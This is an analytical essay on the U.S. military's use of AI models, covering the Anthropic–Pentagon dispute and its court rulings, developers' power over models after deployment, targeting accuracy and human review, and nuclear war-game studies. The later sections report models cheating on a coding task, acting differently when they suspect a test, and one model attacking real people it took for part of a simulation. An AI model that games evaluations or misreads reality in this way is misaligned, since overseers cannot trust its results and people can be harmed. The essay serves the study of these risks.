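In April, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit asked whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them to the Pentagon. Anthropic answered that after deployment it had no visibility into its technology, no control over it and no kill switch. It also said the Pentagon could test models before deployment (Axios, *Anthropic*, 2026). Ramasamy, an Anthropic executive, had already told a court that the company could deliver updates only with the approval of the government and its cloud provider, and that it couldn't read what military users typed (AI News, 2026).

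The California court accepted this account in August, after the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access. The military version, Claude Gov, has a monitoring system that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the system can't block anything. The usage policy was a "purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. This supports OpenAI's claim that other developers relied mainly on usage policies in national security work.

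When a journalist asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know.

| Power after delivery | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI, by its own account | Google, by press reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| See how the military uses the model | No | Yes, through classifiers and cleared staff | Not public |
| Update the model or its safeguards | Only with approval from the government and cloud provider | Yes, for its safeguards | Must adjust safeguards on request |
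| Keep refusals | Trained ones stay until someone replaces or retrains the model | Yes | Trained ones perhaps; filters only if the government agrees |
| Switch the model off | No | Can end the contract if the government breaks it; technical power not public | Not public |

A developer has far more influence over a model before delivery than after, because it trains the model and nobody can fully check the result by reading the weights. But this is true of every developer, and the Pentagon conceded in the California case that Claude was in itself no riskier than any other "black box" model.

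### Who should hold the switch

The government's main argument is that soldiers must be able to rely on their tools. Under the June memorandum, no company or adversary should be able to block, disable or degrade an AI system that missions depend on. A remote switch is dangerous even if the supplier means well, because a hacker or a disgruntled employee might gain control of it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier may criticise the government or decline its business, but that reserving control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations.

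Another argument for government control is that voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of an AI company. Some critics of military AI share this concern, including Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute. She suspects that "minimal refusal" means few or no safeguards, but she also objects to private companies making decisions in war that are a state's responsibility.

The safety case starts from the fact that developers keep discovering things about their models after release. Anthropic didn't find out until August that one of its models had committed a break-in in January, even though it had the full test records. It has no such records for Claude Gov. The Pentagon has the risk scores, but it knows less than Anthropic about how the model came to behave as it does and is less inclined to stop. In his January strategy, Hegseth instructed the department to accept that moving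 too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", and he made delivery of new models within 30 days of public release a primary criterion for future purchases.

The government's objections to the off switch are much stronger than its objections to letting the developer see signs of trouble. A developer couldn't use risk scores, or a summary with the secret details removed, to interrupt a mission, but it could use them to tell the Pentagon that something looked wrong. The Pentagon would still decide what to do. The memorandum requires that somebody be able to monitor and correct these systems.

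### Withdrawing a flawed model

A developer might discover that its model sometimes hides errors in the code it writes while the military is running the same model. The developer could take the public version offline within hours, as Anthropic did in June, but it couldn't do the same with the military's version if it supplied the military the way Anthropic did. It could warn the Pentagon, offer a corrected version and help remove the faulty one. Amodei repeatedly offered to help with removal if the Pentagon decided that Anthropic was the wrong supplier. The 30-day target for new models could speed up a replacement if the developer has a sound model to offer.

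OpenAI may be better placed to shut off its model, because it runs its own classifiers and could presumably set them to block everything. But it may not have the right to do so. The termination right it has described applies when the government breaks the contract, not when OpenAI finds a fault in its own product. The June memorandum also tells officials to make this kind of shutdown impossible.

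Trump directed agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. This is a weak threat to a developer that wants its model out of use, although the developer could lose other government work too. Agencies can also make exceptions of up to a year for mission-critical uses, so a model might stay in use even after its supplier has repeatedly acted against the policies.

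Under the terms known so far, a developer could reliably withdraw a model from the military only with the Pentagon's consent. Without that consent, the developer could refuse to supply the next version, but the flawed model would stay in use until officials chose to replace it.

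## Whether a supplier may refuse military uses: Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic was willing to work for the armed forces. By January 2026, its usage policy for the Pentagon allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and take part in offensive hacking, and the Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. But the policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack targets without human intervention. The dispute over these two uses ended with the government blacklisting Anthropic, an American company. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later reconstructed the events from emails and sworn statements.

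### The talks and the ultimatum

During talks in autumn 2025 about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude wasn't reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. He objected to surveillance because AI made new kinds of monitoring possible that existing law wasn't written to deal with. That objection would grow stronger as models improved, even if they became reliable enough for weapons.

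The Pentagon has said that it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore more about who decides how the military uses Claude than about any planned operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the military would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception. A military would understandably find that requirement intolerable.

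The distrust grew after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January and media reported that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael wrote that such questioning raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon he did not object to the use in question.

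On 24 February, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats conflicted, because the first implied that Claude was too risky to use and the second that the military could not do without it.

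Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then published his own post. Michael wrote a four-page memorandum justifying the designation on Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed it the next day. On 4 March, the day the letter reached Anthropic, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract and said he thought they were "very close".

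### What the government barred, and for whom

A supply-chain risk designation is a finding that buying from a supplier would endanger government systems. It lets the Pentagon exclude that supplier without the usual procedure for banning a contractor. Hegseth made this finding about Anthropic under two statutes, after he and Trump had announced much broader bans.

| Measure | What it barred | Status in late November 2026 |
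|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | Any federal agency from using Anthropic's products | A court has forbidden agencies to carry it out |
| Hegseth's post | Any company that works with the military from doing any business with Anthropic | Struck down |
| Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Anthropic from supplying the Pentagon's national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor | Struck down |
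| Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | The Pentagon and its contractors from building Claude into the Pentagon's systems | In force |

Congress passed the first statute in 2010 because it feared that someone might plant faulty or malicious code in military equipment. The statute covers systems used for intelligence, command and weapons. The law blog Notice & Comment calls the second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, rarely used. Neither designation stops a defence contractor from using Claude in non-military work.

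Hegseth's post had no such limit. AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* quotes Judge Rita Lin's observation that, under the post, a company that used Claude to run its customer service chatbot couldn't have been a defence contractor. The post would also have applied to Amazon and Google, which do business with the Pentagon and run Claude on their servers. If they had obeyed it strictly, Anthropic could have lost most of its computers. The government later conceded in court that no statute supported the order.

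### Judge Lin's two rulings

Anthropic sued on 9 March. It had to file in two courts because only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under the 2018 act. Its other claims went to Judge Lin in San Francisco.

On 26 March, she issued a preliminary injunction, which blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the § 3252 designation while the case continued. She found that these measures were probably illegal retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The injunction left the Pentagon free to replace Claude by any lawful means. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. MeriTalk reported that the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in wartime procurement.

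In her final ruling of 27 August, Judge Lin rejected nearly all of the government's case. To win its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for that response. Lin found most of the evidence for the last point in the government's own documents. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance", and Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk grew as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

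The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract term without saying so publicly. The judge didn't believe this, because the restrictions had been in place for two years, during which officials praised the company and cleared it for classified work. The government had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract said. If the government really feared that, accepting the Pentagon's terms wouldn't have protected the company.

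She also ruled that Anthropic was entitled to notice and a chance to respond before it was shut out. Michael's memorandum relied on the mistaken belief that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation, which the company could easily have corrected. The designation also did not fit § 3252 itself, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or "subvert" a system. She read this as covering covert acts, not an open disagreement about a contract.

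The Pentagon also handled the procedure poorly. Its rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one while negotiating with Anthropic, the company he was assessing. Hegseth had to explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered, but he discussed none in his six identical letters to congressional committees.

Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Judge Lin also stressed that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes. After the ruling, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He was right, because the second designation was still in force.

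### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and the dissent

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

The 2018 act defines the risk more broadly. Like the older law, it covers sabotage and malicious code, but the older law refers to an adversary who may "subvert" a system, while the 2018 act covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique by the industry group CCIA, explains how the majority read those words. To manipulate is to skilfully arrange or control something, and to deny is to decline to allow it, neither of which requires bad intent. On that reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude and denies some of its functions by training it to decline certain tasks. The majority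 accepted that the company might have "noble intentions" but said that the definition depends on what the company does, not why.

Anthropic had pointed out that it cannot access a model once it is deployed. The majority replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old models "trapped in amber". This argument is better than Michael's original one about a remote switch, because it doesn't depend on a technical mistake and the Pentagon does want new models as soon as they appear.

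The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It agreed that Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety is protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused an essential contract term. It excused the lack of advance notice because Anthropic had received the supporting documents on 19 March and responded, and Hegseth had rejected its request for reconsideration on 3 June. The majority wrote that balancing the technology's risks was a job for the president and the secretary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

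Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" must mean something deceptive, because it comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious code. In her view, Congress had not aimed the law at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

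### How both rulings can stand

The two courts judged different designations under different definitions. A developer that openly trains its model to decline some work manipulates it in the broad sense but doesn't subvert anything, so it can be covered by the 2018 act but not by § 3252, the older law. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions about § 3252. Her ruling couldn't bind the D.C. Circuit, because Congress had given that court sole authority to hear challenges under the 2018 act.

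The courts disagree about Hegseth's motive. He made both designations on the same day, after the same quarrel, so it is hard to believe that he meant one to punish speech and the other only to protect his systems. There is evidence for both accounts. He made his threat on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and tied it to the contract term, which supports the D.C. Circuit's view. But a worry about military software doesn't explain why he tried to stop every defence contractor from doing any business with the company. The Pentagon probably acted because Anthropic refused, and went as far as it did because it was angry at the company's public stand.

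The courts also treated the missing notice differently. Judge Lin relied partly on the D.C. Circuit's own decision of 18 August that the government should have let the Chinese company Hesai respond before labelling it a Chinese military company. Five weeks later, the panel in Anthropic's case decided that urgency justified letting Anthropic respond afterwards.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, either by the same panel or by the full D.C. Circuit. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without requiring evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A week later, 17 former national security officials filed a supporting brief, Vincent (2026) reported in DefenseScoop. They argued that the ruling will "threaten all defense contractors"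 because it applies nationwide and no other court can revisit it, although the Supreme Court could. The group is bipartisan, though its best-known members, Susan Rice, Jake Sullivan and Avril Haines, all served Democratic presidents.

The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the court had, in three major cases since 2018, reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

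### The case for the Pentagon

The Pentagon's case is strong even if Anthropic has never meant any harm. A military that relies on a model has to trust whoever trains the next version. It can test that version, but no test covers everything. Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge* that a government lawyer told Judge Lin such models are too "staggeringly enormous and opaque" to evaluate like hardware. A supplier with firm moral views about war has a reason to train them into its product. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the D.C. Circuit's worst case, in which an overly constrained model shuts down unexpectedly and an important operation fails.

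Thayer, whose institute filed the only brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, argues that officials who answer to the public should set the terms of war, and objects to suppliers keeping "a private veto over lawful operations." The difficulty would grow with the number of suppliers, since a military that bought from five developers might have to plan around five different lists of forbidden uses, and any developer could change its list.

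### The case for the supplier

Nearly everyone agrees that the Pentagon didn't have to buy Claude. At the May hearing in Washington, Anthropic argued that a customer who dislikes a product's terms can go elsewhere, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. If the Pentagon stops buying Claude, the company's restrictions no longer affect any operation, so a supply-risk designation has nothing left to protect.

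The government's best reply is that Claude can reach the Pentagon inside a subcontractor's software even if the Pentagon declines to sign with Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit thought that Hegseth could break with Anthropic completely instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. Judge Lin noted that Michael never mentioned this problem in his memorandum and that ordinary procurement rules already seem to deal with risky subcontractors. The problem justifies some way of excluding Claude from the Pentagon's systems, but it doesn't justify calling the company a security threat, still less banning unrelated business.

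The effect on other suppliers is more worrying. Trade associations including TechNet (2026) objected to the Pentagon's use of security findings in what they saw as a commercial dispute, and told the courts about terminated contracts and frozen partnerships. In a separate brief, 38 people who work in AI warned that the measures would discourage the experts who best understand the technology from debating its dangers. The free-speech group FIRE (2026) argued that a developer's safeguards are protected speech.

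The D.C. Circuit's reading could easily apply to other developers. If OpenAI controls its safeguards as it says it does, it has more power to deny a function than Anthropic ever had with Claude Gov. By the majority's definition, OpenAI may be the clearer risk. The Pentagon has not designated it as one because it is content with the company, which could change after a disagreement or under a new secretary.

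The same reading would cover a developer that tried to withdraw a dangerous model, because withdrawal denies all of the model's functions at once and good intentions are no defence. The secretary would still have to find that excluding the company was necessary, and presumably wouldn't if grateful for the warning. But a developer that discovered a serious flaw would have to consider that announcing it might cut off the military would give the secretary grounds to designate it.

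### Leaving the limits to Congress

Elected lawmakers could set the limits, so that neither a chief executive nor a defence secretary would have to. "Any lawful use" would be a much more reassuring term if the law dealt clearly with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. The ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups that supported Anthropic in court, argue that existing law is inadequate to deal with AI surveillance. Amodei told the Pentagon much the same. The 17 former officials add that the Pentagon has not explained why it should be able to conduct mass domestic surveillance, or how it could do so lawfully.

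A statute would answer Thayer's objection, since voters choose the people who write it. It would also bind every supplier equally, so the government couldn't avoid one company's refusal by signing with another. But a law takes years and can be hard to enforce on a classified network, and Axios described Congress as stalled on military AI this spring. A statute also wouldn't cover everything a supplier might reasonably refuse. Lawmakers can decide whether autonomous weapons are acceptable in general, but they know much less than Anthropic does about whether the current version of Claude should run one.

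### What refusing cost Anthropic

Anthropic told Judge Lin that, if all the measures stood, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers tied to the Pentagon, and that its total 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers had contacted it with concerns. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a non-defence agency.

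Defense News reports Anthropic's claim that the designation has already cost it billions of dollars. The company's evidence before Judge Lin was mainly a forecast of what would happen without her injunction, and nobody has published a figure for the business it has lost. A loss of $3 billion would equal about 9% of its revenue for the first nine months of 2026.

Anthropic's growth suggests that it could bear the damage the measures actually did, but most of them had been suspended since March. Judge Lin pointed this out when the government cited the growth as proof that the measures had done little harm. The same caution applies to the company's public offering in November, the largest on record. The § 4713 designation was still in force, but a court had protected the company from three of the four measures, including the one that threatened its computers.

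The most revealing date for the incentive argument is 26 February, before any court had stepped in. Anthropic knew of Hegseth's threat. Its Pentagon award was worth at most $100 million a year, and it stood to lose at least 20 times that. It could have avoided the threat by accepting a term covering uses that the Pentagon said it had no plans for. A company that cared only about money would very likely have accepted, unless it was confident of winning in court or expected refusing to attract other customers.

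So the prospect of losing billions doesn't always decide what a developer does. But Anthropic was refusing only two uses, which is much easier than withdrawing a model. It didn't think Claude was too dangerous to sell, and kept negotiating with the Pentagon over a sale even after the designation. Its refusal also had little effect on what the military could do. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours, with narrower published limits than Anthropic's, and the Pentagon could also use other developers' models.

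Other developers can't count on the same outcome. Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer because nearly all of its income came from elsewhere. A smaller company that depended on military contracts might have gone bankrupt in the 27 days between Hegseth's post and Judge Lin's injunction.

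## Whether the models are reliable enough for military work

Amodei refused to let Claude run autonomous weapons because he thought it would make too many mistakes. Most military work is less dangerous than that, and how reliable a model has to be depends on how much harm its mistakes could do.

| Task | A typical error | What it can cost | Who might catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising documents | The model drops a condition or invents a fact | Wasted time or a poor decision | Anyone who opens the original |
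| Analysing intelligence | It treats an old report as current | A false picture of the enemy | Another analyst with time to check |
| Recommending targets | It lists a civilian building | Civilian deaths | The people who approve the strike |
| Directing weapons | It attacks the wrong thing | Civilian or friendly deaths | Perhaps nobody in time |

Errors can also carry over from one row of this table to the rows below it. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute warned in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that small mistakes in administrative work can accumulate and reach intelligence and command decisions. For example, leaving a report's date out of a summary hardly matters in a travel memo, but it could get people killed if the summary is used in a target file.

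### How 95% accuracy can mean 16%

A high accuracy figure is weak evidence that a targeting system is reliable when real targets are rare. If 100 of 10,000 people or objects are real targets, a model that catches 95% of the targets and wrongly flags 5% of everything else will flag 95 targets and 495 non-targets.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets (100) | 95 | 5 |
| Everything else (9,900) | 495 | 9,405 |

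The model is right about 9,500 of the 10,000, so it is 95% accurate. But only 95 of its 590 flags, about 16%, are real targets. A model that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate.

The share of flags that are right is

b × h / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of real targets among everything examined, h is the share of them that the model catches, and f is the share of everything else that it wrongly flags. With b at 1%, catching every single target would raise the result only from 16% to 17%. To make 90% of the flags right, the model would have to cut f from 5% to about 0.1%.

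If half the objects were real targets, as might be true of vehicles in an enemy column, 95% of the same model's flags would be right. A test with equal numbers of targets and non-targets would therefore make the model look excellent but reveal very little about how it would perform in a city.

### Do officers trust the machine too much?

The military says that people check for false flags. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested how well future officers do this. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. The researchers then gave them advice that was randomly right or wrong, told them it came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and let them change their answer. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from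 nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

On the easier images, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of all trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. In trials where the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%.

At those rates, a human check would remove most of the 495 false flags among the 590. Reviewers who accepted 8% of the false flags and kept all the real ones would leave 135 targets, about 70% of them right. Reviewers who accepted 18% would leave 184, about half of them right. Both results are far better than the 16% that are right without review, but the better one still includes 40 wrong targets.

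Real reviewers could do better or worse than the cadets. The cadets had a guide showing which wing and tail shapes to look for, and no comparable guide exists for deciding whether a man with a phone is a fighter. Their adviser also gave a verdict without reasons, while a language model can produce a fluent argument for a wrong verdict. Kahn and colleagues add that a military could order its staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, and an experiment on individuals can't detect that.

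Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers told them that the adviser, whether an AI or a person, had been extensively tested. This is sensible if the testing was good, but it makes well-trained officers easier to mislead if a supplier exaggerates how well its system was tested.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is probably much too high. Cadets received AI advice on 516 of the easier images, and it should have been right on about 258 of them. The study counts 229 of those 258 as rejections. Since the cadets had identified 77% of the practice images correctly, they had probably already given the right answer in most of the 229 cases and kept it.

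### Language models in nuclear war games

Unlike a question about a picture of an aircraft, a request for advice in a crisis often has no correct answer, so some researchers study models' judgement by having them play war games. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced their intentions, and could lie. The game occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident.

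Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides of a match against itself.

| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use | Reached threats of a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

Payne's figure of 95% is the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as alerts and posturing, and doesn't mean that they used nuclear weapons. Gemini did choose all-out war deliberately. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from simulated accidents, though the model had already chosen a very aggressive option each time.

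The most useful finding for a military buyer is how much GPT-5.2 changed when it had a deadline. It reached tactical nuclear use in one of six open-ended appearances and in all eight with a time limit. Anyone who had tested it only in open-ended games would have thought it the most peaceful of the three. (The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the story.)

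None of the models ever chose any of the eight concession options, even when losing. The models also sometimes noticed a danger and then dismissed it. In one game, Gemini wrote that its opponent's bluffs might hide preparations for a real strike, but predicted that no strike would come, and then lost to one.

The games can't show what a model would do in a real crisis, or how a president would respond to its advice. Nobody has proposed putting Claude in charge of a nuclear power, and a model that plays a reckless leader in a story may still give sensible advice to a real one. The prompts gave one of the two countries a risk-tolerant leader, and every game ended with a declared winner, even after nuclear strikes. No people played the same scenarios, so it's unclear whether they would have shown more restraint. Payne cites a 2024 experiment in which language models were more aggressive than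 national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis, but those models are long out of date, and the three in Payne's games are no longer the best available either.

### Reported use in Venezuela and Iran

The evidence that American forces used Claude to capture Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026 comes from unnamed people familiar with the matter. They told the Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by To Vima, that Claude was used through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. The Pentagon declined to comment, and Anthropic wouldn't discuss any specific operation. Reuters couldn't immediately verify the story (*US used Anthropic's Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Journal didn't report what Claude did. It could have summarised documents or helped choose which sites to bomb, and those uses require very different levels of reliability.

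More is known about the use of AI in the war against Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, confirmed that AI tools helped his staff process data in seconds and said that commanders kept the final decisions, according to Ground News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in war against Iran*. Most of the details come from the Washington Post, which reported that American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, according to The News' *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). Three people familiar with the system told the Post that it supplied targets and ranked them in real time, according to OODA Loop. The Decoder adds that Maven suggested hundreds of targets with exact coordinates and, according to The Guardian, also recommended weapons and assessed the legal grounds for a strike.

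Accounts differ on how much of this Claude did. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as an add-on that coordinates Maven's other parts and does not itself recommend targets. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a somewhat larger role for language models. A former technology chief of the Maven programme said language models can find patterns in thousands of detections and help analysts develop possible courses of action.

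These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Maven contains several kinds of AI. Image-recognition models find vehicles and buildings, and a separate algorithm ranks the aircraft or missiles that could hit them. Maven could therefore have suggested hundreds of targets without Claude choosing any. But an assistant that summarises the evidence still influences which targets people pick, even without making a formal recommendation.

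The worst known error of the campaign was a Tomahawk missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, which killed 175 people by Defense One's count. The Pentagon found in its preliminary investigation that the building had belonged to the military base next door until it was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. Defense One concludes that Maven let the military choose targets faster than people could check them.

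That may be right, but the preliminary findings point to an out-of-date record, and planners made that kind of mistake long before AI. Nobody has shown publicly that Claude or any other model contributed. The case shows a limit of testing models in isolation, since a model that never misread a document would still have passed on the false entry.

The pace of the campaign is also weaker evidence than it seems of how carefully people checked the targets. A thousand strikes in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but several teams can work at once, and planners build much of a target list before a war starts. Outsiders could judge the checking only if the military published how long reviewers spent on each target.

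### What the Pentagon has said about testing

When the Pentagon made its four awards in July 2025, it wouldn't say whether it had tested the models first. An official told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon would assess risks and opportunities while building prototypes, and referred to "risk management practices". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's first AI centre, thought it should have explained how it would test the models with the companies. He had done so when he ran the centre, without giving away secrets.

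Khlaaf was harsher, saying that the models' public test results would probably not meet the usual standards for critical military systems and that the Pentagon had just halved its operational testing office. Anthropic pointed to its safety certification and to public rankings of how well Claude resisted manipulation and avoided making things up. Those rankings measure useful qualities, but not how often a model misreads a surveillance report.

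The Pentagon's public statements about the quality of Claude's replacements are mostly Emil Michael's comments, reported by Vincent, on which models users like and how fast they are. Preference and speed matter to someone with a deadline, but a fast model that users like can still give wrong answers.

The need for secrecy is a fair reason to withhold the test questions, and perhaps the results for particular weapons, but a weaker reason not to disclose who ran the tests, whether the testers were independent of the supplier, and which tasks a model failed.

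### When a model suspects a test

Even a thorough test is a reliable guide only if the model behaves the same way in use. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was being evaluated. The model could have considered this and still acted as it would have otherwise, so the figure doesn't measure how often its behavior changed.

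Some evidence suggests that models act differently when they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). The company didn't report whether those choices became better or worse.

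peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the effect in a small experiment. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a programming task in 34% of attempts. When the prompt included a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in only 7%. The older Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covers a single task, so it's only a hint of the general pattern. But a tester who saw only the 7% would have underestimated the problem almost fivefold.

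A model that suspects it is being tested can also look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real work, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose raised its score, and telling it a false purpose lowered it. A military therefore can't correct test results by assuming that real behaviour is always somewhat worse.

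The opposite mistake, taking a real situation for a simulated one, may be more dangerous. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 attacked real people in the British institute's July security incident after wrongly concluding that they were part of a simulation. Armed forces hold exercises all the time, so a model that helps with both exercises and operations could plausibly confuse the two.

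### The case for using them

People make terrible mistakes without AI. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's computer system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

Analysts also can't look at everything they collect. A satellite company's technology chief told CSIS in 2022 that one person would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drone footage went unwatched. A model reviewing this material could spot a family entering a house, or compare every building on an old target list with last week's pictures. That comparison might have saved the school in Minab.

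In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the output of a targeting team of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS thinks the system can speed up decisions without making them worse, but doesn't give error rates or figures for civilian deaths. Twenty people with good tools may make better decisions than 2,000 did with printouts, but they have much less time for each target.

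Greater speed can cancel out an improvement in accuracy. Suppose a military without AI strikes 100 targets a day and gets 4% of them wrong, which is 4 mistakes a day. With AI, it strikes 1,000 a day and gets 2% wrong, which is 20 mistakes a day. If the war requires 5,000 strikes either way, AI halves the number of mistakes from 200 to 100. But if the military keeps striking because it can find more targets, it passes 200 mistakes after ten days. Whether civilians are safer depends as much on how commanders use the extra speed as on how good the model is.

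### What evidence would settle the question

The models are probably already good enough to summarise documents, provided that somebody reads the original before acting on anything important. Their reliability for intelligence analysis is harder to judge from outside, because a model can help analysts find a report and then mislead them about what it means. The public evidence doesn't establish that the models are reliable enough to recommend targets, and it supports Amodei's caution about using them to direct weapons. In the example, a weapon that acted on all 590 flags would attack 495 wrong targets.

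To change that assessment, the Pentagon would have to publish how often a model's flags are right in realistic wartime conditions. It would also need to give the same cases to analysts working without the model, since a 5% error rate could be much worse or much better than theirs. Civilian deaths per strike and the number of strikes would both be needed to judge whether better analysis was sparing civilians.

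Testers need about 3,000 independent cases in a row without a mistake to be 95% confident that a model picks a wrong target less than once in 1,000 times. Hegseth wants new models within 30 days of their public release, so testers would have to verify about 100 cases a day for each new version. They could reuse old cases in which investigators later established the truth, though the famous ones may be in a model's training data.

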